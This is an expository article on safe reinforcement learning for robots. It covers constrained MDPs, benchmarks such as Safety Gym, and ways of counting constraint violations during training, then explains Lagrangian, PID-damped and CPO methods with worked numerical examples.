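# Safe reinforcement learning: simulated rollouts, real-environment data and constraint violations during training

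## The learning problem: reward, cost and two sources of experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a score, and learns to favour the actions that scored well. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints, such as a ban on collisions, that the agent should respect while it pursues a high score. Because the agent learns by trial and error, it may violate these constraints during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that may damage itself, the factory or people nearby while it learns to assemble a new product.

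An agent can avoid causing harm during training by making its mistakes in a simulation, but a robot that looks safe in an inaccurate simulation may still crash outside it. According to Ray, Achiam and Amodei in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most of the field's successes up to 2019 came from training in simulation. They nevertheless expected training to move into the real world wherever engineers cannot build a good enough simulator, especially where the agent deals with people. Real interaction provides accurate data, but every mistake made while collecting them happens in the real world. Comparing the two approaches requires knowing exactly what the agent optimises and what counts as a violation.

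### Reward, policy and return

Suppose a small wheeled robot, the agent, must drive to a marked spot in a cluttered room without touching the obstacles. At each short time step *t*, the robot is in a *state* $s_t$, which consists of its position, heading and speed, and the locations of the goal and the obstacles. It chooses an *action* $a_t$, here a command to its wheels, and the environment returns a next state drawn from a transition probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The agent does not know $P$; if it did, it could plan a safe route before moving at all.

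A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; in recent work it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters. After each step the agent receives a *reward* $r_t$, a number that is high when the robot gets closer to the goal. The agent tries to maximise the *expected return*, the average over many runs of the summed rewards:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

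The *discount factor* $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The expectation is needed because the starting position, the policy's choices and the environment's response can all be random.

### Cost, a limit and the constrained problem

Nothing so far gives the robot a reason to avoid obstacles. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward at each contact, but the designer must then choose its size. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a release post for a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and is fined for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the best policy is to drive recklessly. Ray and colleagues add that too large a fine can leave the agent unable to learn anything, and that no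 formula gives the right fine for a desired level of safety before training starts. They also say that a fine that works well for the finished policy does not enforce safety during training.

The usual alternative is to keep a separate account. Each step carries a *cost* $c_t$, for instance 1 if the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a *cost limit* $d$. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

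$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

The designer now sets a limit on contact, and the algorithm works out the trade-off between contact and reward. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. Policies that stay within every limit are *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return.

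Cost limits from two papers are comparable only if both sum costs in the same way. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues sum costs without discounting over an episode (one run from start to reset) of 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25. A robot that touches something on 2.5% of its steps reaches that limit. The same robot has a discounted cost of 2.5 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so a discounted limit of 25 would be ten times as lenient.

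### Safe when, and how strictly?

The CMDP specifies which policy the agent should end up with, but not how the agent may behave during training. Papers that all use the word "safe" have quite different requirements for this behavior.

The weakest safety requirement applies only to the final policy. A robot may hit the furniture many times during training, provided that its final policy avoids collisions. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) explicitly assume that training happens in simulation or in a controlled setting that contains the violations.

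A second requirement is that every policy in the sequence $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_N$ produced during learning must satisfy $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$. Achiam and colleagues built their method around this requirement. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also imposes it, for every episode that the agent spends in the real environment. The requirement is natural for a robot that learns while it works, but it still limits only the average cost. Suppose the robot jams itself against a wall for all 1,000 steps of one episode in 40 and touches nothing in the other 39. Its policy has an average cost of 25 and is therefore feasible under the limit above.

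Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to the CMDP for this reason: it can permit rare catastrophic failures. They ask for safety at every time step. With $F$ as the set of failure states, the condition reads

$$\Pr\left[s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t\right] = 1$$

and they want it to hold during training as well. This is a lot to ask of an agent that does not know the dynamics, and their proof assumes a mechanism that can already recognise and replace every unsafe action.

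A demand can be strict about time steps and relaxed about training, so these demands cannot all be ranked on a single scale of strictness. Wagner and colleagues, for example, require zero cost at every step, but only from the finished policy. They also point out that the averaged and stepwise conditions are equivalent when the limit is zero. Costs cannot be negative, so an expected cost of zero rules out any violation with positive probability. The difference between the two conditions matters only for positive limits, which most studies use.

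### Where the experience comes from

An agent can gather experience in the *real environment*, where constraint violations count, or in a substitute for it. The substitute is either a *learned model*, which the agent fits to its own recorded data to predict the next state, or a *hand-built simulator*, a physics program that engineers write from their knowledge of the machine. Either can produce a simulated *rollout*, in which the policy chooses an action from some starting state, the model or simulator supplies the next state, and the process repeats.

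The method of Wendl and colleagues follows a loop that, stripped of its details, is common to much of the field:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment for an episode and record every state, action, reward, cost and next state.
2. Refit the learned model to all the data recorded so far.
3. Produce simulated rollouts in the model and use them to improve the policy.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

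Training violations can happen only in step 1. If the robot drives into a chair during step 3, the collision is simulated, and the program records only a predicted cost.

*Model-free* methods skip step 2 and the rollouts of step 3, and improve the policy directly from the recorded experience. They have no predictor that could be wrong, but they need a lot of data. Ray and colleagues argue that model-free methods that discard old data after each update face a basic limit, because the agent must keep having unsafe experiences to keep learning about them. *Model-based* methods run the whole loop. They can reuse one recorded collision in thousands of imagined ones, so they should need fewer real steps and collisions, as long as the model error (the difference between predicted and actual next states) stays small where it matters.

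A hand-built simulator can replace the learned model in step 3. Because it needs no data from the agent, all training can take place before the agent's first step in the real environment. The risk is then the sim-to-real gap, the mismatch between the simulator and the real machine.

An agent can combine these options. Wendl and colleagues trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, a task very close to the running example. They first trained a cautious policy in a hand-built simulator. The car then drove in the real world, and the agent fitted a model to those drives and practised in that model between episodes.

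The amount of real driving matters as much for practical reasons as for safety. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps and their four-legged one for 100 million. At 60 steps a second, the control rate of the race car, 10 million steps take about 46 hours of uninterrupted driving. A robot that stayed exactly at the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode would make 250,000 of them over those 10 million steps.

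### The benchmarks

Four groups of test environments recur in this literature. Three run on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide, as does most of the fourth, Safety-Gymnasium.

| Benchmark | Robots and tasks | What incurs cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained MuJoCo locomotion | Simulated legged and swimming bodies that earn reward by moving forward | Usually speed | 25 per episode in the Safety-Gymnasium version |
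| Safety Gym (2019) | Point, Car and four-legged Doggo; reach a goal, press a button or push a box | 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction, otherwise 0 | 25 per 1,000-step episode in the original experiments |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | The same robots plus Ant and Racecar; more tasks, including multi-agent and camera-based ones | As in Safety Gym, plus speed and boundary walls | 25 per episode |
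| Real-World RL suite (2020) | Swing up a pole on a cart; walk with a two-legged walker, a quadruped or a humanoid | Yes-or-no checks on joint angles, joint speeds, falls, contact forces and the like | Each study sets its own |

In the locomotion tasks, reward and cost conflict directly because both rise with speed. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes six of these tasks and reports results for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs. PPO's cost was 38 times the limit with the humanoid and 6.6 times with the swimmer, but only 1.9 times on the task closest to the running example, in which the Point robot drives to a goal among hazards. The same percentage reduction in cost can therefore meet the limit on one task and leave the cost far above it on another.

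Safety Gym has 18 environments with constraints, spread across two levels of clutter, and shuffles the layout at the start of each episode so that the agent cannot memorise a route. Hazards are flat circles that the robot can drive through, pillars are solid, vases are fragile, and "gremlins" move about. Contact with an object counts as unsafe only if the cost function penalises it. In the easier version of the goal task, for example, the room contains a vase, but hitting it adds no cost. Ray and colleagues left the cost limit to the user rather than building it into the environment, and the limit of 25 they used in their own experiments became customary.

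*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes the Real-World RL suite, which adds some of the difficulties of physical systems to existing simulated control tasks. These include delays, noise, stuck sensors and parts whose dimensions change. In the cart-and-pole task, three constraints limit the cart's position on the track, its acceleration, and the pole's rotation speed when it is nearly upright. A coefficient between 0 (harder) and 1 (easier) sets how tight each constraint is. The two algorithms in the paper's constraint experiment trained for 30,000 episodes per task without using the constraints, so their violation counts are a baseline for learning that doesn't try to avoid violations. Later studies choose among the constraints, so violation counts from the same suite may measure different things.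 For example, *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) uses one constraint per robot: pole speed for the cart, joint speed for the walker and joint angle for the quadruped.

### "Real" environments that are simulated

In all of these benchmarks, the environment where violations count is a physics engine. It can still stand in for a real system because the agent cannot read its equations. The agent submits an action and gets back a state, as it would from a robot, and a model fitted to those states has errors relative to the engine. Researchers can therefore use a benchmark to show that one method makes fewer mistakes than another on a system whose equations neither is given, and they can repeat the test with new random seeds without damaging equipment.

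A simulated benchmark cannot show how many collisions a physical robot would have. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, "though not exact simulations of" them, and Ji and colleagues warn that results may transfer poorly to complex real applications. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that a perfect simulated environment offers a full view of the system, no delay and often no randomness. This makes it easier to predict than hardware, so methods that rely on a learned model probably look better on a plain benchmark than they would on a physical robot. To test methods that use a hand-built simulator, the experimenter also has to create the sim-to-real gap. Wendl and colleagues chose the size of that gap in their benchmark tests, training a first policy under altered dynamics and then continuing under the "true" ones.

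The practice continues. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on a simulated cart-pole and on the MuJoCo walker, a body with 17 state variables and six actuators. Hardware experiments such as the race car remain valuable because they include effects that physics engines tend to leave out. For the race car, these were the randomness that comes with fast control, and delays in both the car's response and the motion-capture system that tracked it.

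## How constraint violations during training are counted

A training run in the real environment produces one cost per step. To compare two methods, researchers reduce each run's costs to a few numbers, and their choice of numbers can reverse the ranking. Researchers had not agreed on which numbers to use when Safety Gym came out in 2019. Ray and colleagues describe some earlier researchers, including Achiam, who compared curves of expected cost and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes, and others who counted how often the agent entered an undesired state.

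### The common measures

A run has $K$ episodes. Episode $k$ lasts $T_k$ steps in the real environment, and $C_k$ is the sum of its step costs.

The *mean episode cost* is

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k$$

and researchers check whether it is at or below the limit $d$. Often they average over the last few episodes only, to estimate the expected cost of the final policy. An average over the whole run mixes the costs of many different policies.

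The *number of violating episodes* is

$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[C_k > d]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 25, an episode with a cost of 26 adds as much to $V$ as an episode with a cost of 1,000.

The *cumulative training cost* and Safety Gym's *cost rate* are

$$C_{\text{total}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{C_{\text{total}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k}$$

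Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate $\rho_c$ as the measure of safety during training, alongside the return and cost of the final policy. If $T$ is the average episode length, the average cost per training episode is within the limit $d$ exactly when $\rho_c T \le d$. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the cost rate can be at most 0.025. Ray and colleagues count all costs, including those below the limit, because equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. They concede that a very long run can "average away" bad behaviour early in training. Suppose a robot makes 20,000 unsafe contacts in its first million steps and none after that. Its cost rate is 0.02 after a million steps and 0.002 after ten million, although the damage is the same.

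Ray and colleagues also want the measure to cover everything the agent did during training, rather than separate test episodes. The agent can behave very differently in the two. For example, the method in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) replaces suspicious actions with cautious ones during training but uses a less conservative rule in evaluation, so a cost measured in evaluation would reflect behaviour that never occurred in training.

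Yu and colleagues end an episode at its first violation and assign that violation a cost of 1. If the limit is also zero, $V$ equals $C_{\text{total}}$, so "training violations" has only one meaning.

Two other measures take the return into account. The *cost before a given return* $R$ is the cost that the agent runs up until its policy first earns that return:

$$C_{\text{before}}(R) = \sum_{k=1}^{k_R} C_k, \qquad k_R = \min\{k : J_r(\pi_k) \ge R\}$$

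Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, plot return against the total number of violations so far, and a reader can take this measure from the curve for any $R$. To average over four simulated robots with different reward scales, they also compute *return divided by violations*:

$$\frac{J_r(\pi_K)/R_{\max}}{V}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the maximum return on the task. This ratio is hard to interpret. A learner with a tenth of the maximum return after one fall scores 0.1, and so does a learner with the full return after ten falls. The ratio has no value before the first violation, and the robots with the fewest falls dominate the average: full return after 5 falls scores 0.2, and full return after 500 falls scores 0.002. The cost before a given return avoids these problems, but somebody has to choose $R$, and a method that never reaches $R$ gets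 no score.

### Two learners with the same average

Suppose two learners each train for five episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Learner A's episode costs are 0, 50, 0, 50 and 25, and learner B's are 30, 30, 30, 30 and 5.

| Measure | Learner A | Learner B | Safer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 25 | 25 | Tie |
| Cumulative training cost | 125 | 125 | Tie |
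| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | Tie |
| Violating episodes | 2 | 4 | A |
| Total excess over the limit | 50 | 20 | B |
| Worst episode | 50 | 30 | B |
| Last episode | 25 | 5 | B |

The relevant row depends on what the cost represents. If every contact scratches the robot a little, both learners did the same damage, and Ray and colleagues are right to count all of the cost. If the cost is heat in a motor that can safely shed 25 units per episode, only the excess does harm, and B is better. If a technician has to inspect the robot after every episode over the limit, A needs half as many inspections as B.

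### Regret with and without cancellation

Theorists measure learning with *regret*, the accumulated gap between the policies that the agent played and the best feasible policy. In a constrained problem there is one regret for reward and another for cost. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define two versions of each. For a single cost, the two versions of the constraint regret are

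$$\text{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad \text{Reg}_+(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

Here $J_c(\pi_k)$ is the expected cost of the policy played in episode $k$, summed over the episode without discounting. In $\text{Reg}$, the signed version, an episode below the limit offsets one above it, which Efroni and colleagues call "error cancellations". $\text{Reg}_+$ adds up only the amounts above the limit. A bound on $\text{Reg}_+$ therefore also bounds $\text{Reg}$, but the reverse does not hold.

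If the costs of A and B are the expected costs of their policies, both learners have a signed regret of zero, while their excess-only regrets are 50 and 20. Efroni and colleagues' algorithms must also keep the signed regret small after every episode, so they can't violate the constraint for half the run and offset the violations later. This condition doesn't prevent oscillation. A's running total is −25, 0, −25, 0, 0 and never rises above zero, while B's is 5, 10, 15, 20, 0. The signed regret therefore shows no violation by A even when checked after every episode, and B looks better than A only when safe episodes no longer cancel unsafe ones.

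Safety Gym's cost rate has the same weakness. When all episodes have $T$ steps,

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{T}\left(d + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k - d)\right)$$

so the cost rate is the signed regret in other units, with observed costs in place of expected ones. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady run, and that the steady run is clearly preferable.

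Efroni and colleagues analyse four algorithms for problems with finitely many states and actions. For two that plan by linear programming, they prove that $\text{Reg}_+$ grows no faster than about $\sqrt{K}$, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero as training goes on. The other two are Lagrangian methods, which raise a penalty on cost when the agent is over the limit and lower it when the agent is under. For these, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed regret, also by about $\sqrt{K}$. That guarantee applies to a mixture policy, which picks one of the $K$ played policies at random before each episode, and every second policy played may still be unsafe.

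Efroni and colleagues left open whether Lagrangian methods could do better. This matters because most modern safe reinforcement learning with neural networks uses them, as Müller, Alatur and colleagues point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024). They credit *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) with the first bound on $\text{Reg}_+$ for one type of Lagrangian algorithm, but consider that algorithm too computationally demanding. Their own algorithm, which requires less computation, adds terms that damp oscillations in the policy and the penalty. They prove that its $\text{Reg}_+$ grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$.

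Müller and colleagues explain that such a bound limits how many episodes can exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more. Each of these episodes adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the total, so there can be at most $\text{Reg}_+(K)/\varepsilon$ of them. For learner B, with a total of 20, at most four episodes can exceed the limit by 5 or more, and four did. The share of such episodes goes to zero as $K$ grows, but the decrease is very slow with an exponent of 0.93. Halving the bound on the share takes well over 10,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for $\sqrt{K}$. Müller and colleagues report that their simulations did better than the theory predicts.

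They do not guarantee safety in every episode. They argue that nobody can without further assumptions, because an agent that knows neither the costs nor the dynamics can't tell that an action is unsafe before trying it at least once.

Their simulations use one small, randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and a constraint that they built to conflict with the reward. The standard Lagrangian algorithm kept swinging above and below the limit throughout the run, and a higher learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller. With the damped algorithm, the swings died down. The standard algorithm did better than the damped one by signed regret but worse by excess-only regret, so the ranking flipped in an actual experiment just as it does for A and B.

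Even $\text{Reg}_+$ depends on expected cost, which an experimenter never observes directly. The robot that jams itself against a wall in one episode out of 40, on average, has an expected cost exactly at the limit. Its $\text{Reg}_+$ is therefore zero however long it runs, but its observed cost exceeds the limit by 975 in each episode where it jams. Summing the observed excess therefore gives a larger violation than $\text{Reg}_+$, and for rare disasters the observed number is more informative.

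### Oscillation in larger experiments

Neural-network agents show the same swings. The *Case Study* in the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, compares several algorithms on four tasks, with 10 million training steps and five random seeds. It plots the distribution of all episode costs during training, rather than one average, and examines the largest violation and how often episodes stay below the limit.

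PPO-Lagrangian, a popular baseline, earned some of the highest rewards but swung widely around the limit. It had larger extremes than the alternatives and exceeded the limit in more episodes. A variant that adjusts the penalty with a PID controller, a standard control-engineering method that responds to the trend of an error as well as its size, had much smaller extremes. Another algorithm, P3O, oscillated less in exchange for a little less reward.

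A learning curve can hide constraint violations because it usually shows an average over seeds. If the permitted cost is 25 per episode, and one seed produces costs of 0, 50, 0, 50 while another produces 50, 0, 50, 0, their average is a flat line at 25, which shows no violation. The distribution of single-episode costs would show that half the episodes had twice the permitted cost.

OmniSafe's two features can also rank learners differently. Learner A has the worse extreme (50 against 30), but three of its five episodes are within the limit, compared with one of B's. The plots also leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which is common practice, but in a safety study those points may be the worst accidents. The case study is good evidence that the oscillation exists but weaker evidence of how bad it gets, especially as the text gives no numbers.

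### Equal steps, equal episodes or equal return

Every count of violations also needs a stopping point. Take two learners that train a walking robot, where a fall is a violation and ends the episode. The slow learner falls once every 1,000 steps and needs a million steps to reach a target return. The fast learner falls once every 200 steps but reaches the target after 50,000. (The numbers are invented, and the rates are constant for simplicity.)

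After 250 episodes, each learner has fallen 250 times. After 50,000 steps, the slow learner has fallen 50 times and the fast one 250 times, or five times as often. By the time each reaches the target return, the slow learner has fallen 1,000 times, four times as often as the fast one, which has still fallen only 250 times. Which learner appears safer therefore depends on whether falls are compared after the same number of episodes, after the same number of steps, or when each learner reaches the target return.

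This is the central difficulty in comparing model-free and model-based methods, because the main advantage of a learned model is that it reduces the number of real steps needed. Yu and colleagues argue that model-free methods need many more interactions with the environment, and so "more violations inevitably happen during learning". Their argument applies when methods are compared at equal return. At equal steps, needing less data reduces violations only if the agent also becomes safe sooner. Ray and colleagues compare agents after equal numbers of interactions, which is sensible when both will keep operating for the same time. If training stops as soon as the robot is good enough, the number of violations before it reaches a given return is the fairer measure.

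Zhang and Guo's results cast doubt on the word "inevitably". They trained four methods for a million steps on each of four simulated robots and plotted return against violations. Their model-free method needed more violations than a model-based competitor to earn good returns on two of the robots, but did better than it on the other two. Three runs per method are too few to prove that the two methods are equally good, but the results suggest that a model-free agent can keep its violations low if it learns to recognise danger early.

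The same study shows why an equal number of episodes is a poor basis for comparing methods. Zhang and Guo's method stops an episode when the predicted probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds 0.9, before any violation has occurred. This produces extra episodes that are short and free of violations, which lowers the count per episode. It may also lower the total count in simulation, because the physics engine resets the robot to its feet when an episode ends. A real robot that is already tipping over would probably still fall.

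### The safety of doing nothing

A robot that never leaves a safe starting position in Safety Gym's goal task with fixed hazards has a cost of zero, as does a robot that has not learned to run in a locomotion task with a speed limit. Any measure that ignores return will rank such agents among the safest. For example, Wagner and colleagues reported in 2025 that an algorithm called C-TRPO, with the cost limit set to zero, trained Hopper, a one-legged robot, to a mean cost of less than 0.00001. None of its recorded episodes contained a violation, to the precision reported, but its return was 4.2. Achiam and colleagues' method had a return of 880 on the same task with a cost of zero.

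The bias is reversed when a fall counts as a violation. An untrained walker looks dangerous because it falls almost at once, and a method that quickly learns to walk also quickly stops violating the constraint. A ranking of methods on Zhang and Guo's tasks may therefore not hold for tasks with speed limits or obstacles.

Wagner and colleagues propose two measures to expose idle agents. For $M$ evaluated episodes with returns $R_m$ and costs $C_m$, they are

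$$\text{safety probability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[C_m = 0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R_m\,\mathbf{1}[C_m = 0]$$

An episode with any violation therefore adds nothing to the safe reward, and neither does an episode in which the robot stands still. On the task where the Point robot drives to a goal, an algorithm called CUP earned a return of 7.2 but a safe reward of only 0.95, because just 15% of its episodes were free of violations. Wagner and colleagues' method had a mean cost of 18 on the same task, below the usual limit of 25, but 32% of its episodes still contained at least one violation.

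Safe reward sets the return of an unsafe episode to zero, which raises the average when that return is negative. On this task, it improves C-TRPO's score from −2.5 to −2.2. Wagner and colleagues mark negative values and exclude them when picking the best method, so their ranking avoids the problem. Anyone who reuses the measure should do the same.

### What papers of 2025 and 2026 report

Recent papers differ in whether they measure constraint violations during training. Wagner and colleagues report return, cost, safety probability and safe reward only at the end of training. Their return and cost are averages over the last 50 episodes of a 20-million-step run. At 1,000 steps per episode, those episodes make up 0.25% of the run. *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, an earlier set of test environments, could be used to study safety during training, but its developers did not address that question either.

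Wendl and colleagues (2026) and Oh and colleagues (2025) set requirements that apply during training, so a final average cannot show whether those requirements were met. Checking them requires counting the episodes that exceed Wendl and colleagues' per-episode limit and the steps that are unsafe under Oh and colleagues' stepwise condition.

The final policy's constraint violations are a poor guide to those during training. In Ray and colleagues' original Safety Gym experiments, PPO-Lagrangian's final policies exceeded the cost limit by 2.6% of the amount that plain PPO's did, on average over 18 environments. Its cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5% of PPO's. The limit allows part of that cost, but the reduction during training was still far smaller than the reduction in final violations. The ranking of methods can also depend on which measure is used. TRPO-Lagrangian, which applies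 the same kind of penalty to another standard algorithm, had a smaller final violation than PPO-Lagrangian (1.8%) but a higher cost rate (26.5%), though with three seeds per environment neither gap is large enough to prefer one algorithm over the other.

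## Constrained policy optimisation on real-environment data

Lagrangian methods violate constraints during training because the designer specifies only a cost limit, and the methods find the right penalty on cost by exceeding that limit and then adjusting the penalty. Later researchers have tried to speed up this adjustment, predict the cost of an update before making it, or learn more from each violation. Most of their methods are model-free, so every cost in their data comes from the real environment.

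### The Lagrangian method step by step

A Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the fine per unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment for a batch of episodes.
2. Average the episode costs to get an estimate $\hat J_c$.
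3. Raise the multiplier if the estimate is above the limit and lower it if it is below: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K_I(\hat J_c - d)\big)$, where $K_I$ is a learning rate.
4. Update the policy to increase $J_r - \lambda J_c$, and go back to step 1.

At the correct multiplier, the penalty exactly offsets the extra reward from slightly riskier driving, and the policy settles at the constraint limit. However, reaching that point takes too long.

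In an invented example, a robot has an episode cost limit of 25, and each policy update changes its episode cost by $10(1-\lambda)$. Without a penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the cost rises by 10 per update because reckless behaviour earns more reward. At $\lambda = 1$, the correct value, the cost stays constant, and at $\lambda = 2$ it falls by 10. A real policy would respond less regularly. The robot starts at the limit with $\lambda = 0$ and $K_I = 0.05$.

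| Update | Cost, plain method | Multiplier, plain method | Cost, proportional term added | Multiplier, proportional term added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.50 | 35 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.25 | 35 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 1.88 | 30 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 28.8 | 2.06 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 18.1 | 1.72 | 22.5 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 10.9 | 1.02 | 22.5 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 10.8 | 0.30 | 23.8 | 0.88 |
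| 9 | 17.7 | 0 | 25 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 27.7 | 0.14 | 25.6 | 1.00 |

With the plain method, the multiplier doesn't pass the correct value until update 3, when the cost has already reached 40. The multiplier then keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, and at update 5 it is twice the correct value, although the cost has almost fallen back to the limit. The robot becomes far too cautious, the multiplier falls back to zero, and at update 10 the cost exceeds the limit again.

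Each row of the table represents a batch of real driving. Wagner and colleagues used 20,000 steps per update, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. With batches of that size, the overshoot in updates 2 to 5 would last 80 episodes and produce 825 more unsafe steps than the limit allows.

### Damping the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the oscillation to the fact that the multiplier is a running sum of past excesses. Control engineers call this integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller produces exactly this pattern, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. The remedy is to add the other two terms of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

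$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta = \hat J_c - d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running sum of excesses (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the plain method.

The right-hand columns of the table use $K_P = 0.05$. At update 2, the excess of 10 now counts twice, once in the sum and once directly, so the multiplier reaches 1 immediately. The direct part shrinks as soon as the cost falls, so the multiplier comes down in time. The cost peaks at 35 instead of 40, and the total excess over the first nine updates drops from 41 to 25.

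The derivative term can raise the multiplier before any violation. If the robot's cost had risen by 10 as it approached the limit, a $K_D$ of 0.05 would put the multiplier at 0.5 in update 1, when the cost had not yet exceeded the limit. The peak would then be 32.5.

Raising the multiplier's learning rate is a simpler way to reduce the oscillations. It did reduce them in Stooke and colleagues' experiments, but it also made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the return. The convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods also rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, and a slow multiplier can allow many unsafe policies during training.

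Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments with the plain method. They then tried a wide range of learning rates in four environments, with four runs per setting, and summed the excess over the limit across each run to estimate the excess-only regret $\text{Reg}_+$. Proportional control reduced this sum in all four environments at every learning rate below 0.1. When the four-legged Doggo robot had to press buttons, the derivative term also removed the overshoot and slowed the rise towards the limit.

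Later results are mixed. OmniSafe's case study found much smaller extremes with PID control, but *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On its goal task for the Car robot, training episodes had a mean cost of 13.7 with PID-Lagrangian, 16.7 with TRPO-Lagrangian and 19.9 with no constraint. The worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID-Lagrangian and at least 68 with no constraint. The multiplier responds only to the average cost, so it can lower the average while the worst episodes get worse.

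Even a well-tuned controller reacts to episodes the robot has already driven. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still warns that a policy may violate constraints while the multiplier adapts, and that physical systems often need separate safeguards during training.

### Predicting the cost of an update

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the limit. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), therefore works out the penalty from scratch at each update, and it estimates what a new policy would cost before the robot tries it. The estimate, called the surrogate cost, uses only data from the old policy $\pi_k$:

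$$\tilde J_c(\pi) = J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

The cost advantage $A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then returning to the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The expectation is over states drawn from $d^{\pi_k}$, the distribution of states that the old policy visits, and actions drawn from the new policy. If turning left beside a hazard usually led to contact in the old data, a new policy that turns left there more often gets a higher surrogate cost, which can be computed without any new driving.

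The surrogate goes wrong because a policy that acts differently also ends up in different places. A robot that turns left more often may reach a corner of the room that the old policy never entered, where the data say nothing about hazards. CPO therefore keeps each new policy close to the old one, inside a *trust region*:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde J_c(\pi) \le d, \quad \bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

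$A_r$ is the corresponding advantage for reward. $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities of two policies differ, and $\delta$ sets the size of the region.

Achiam and colleagues prove that one such update can exceed the limit by only a bounded amount:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon = \max_s \Big|\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{k+1}}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\Big|$$

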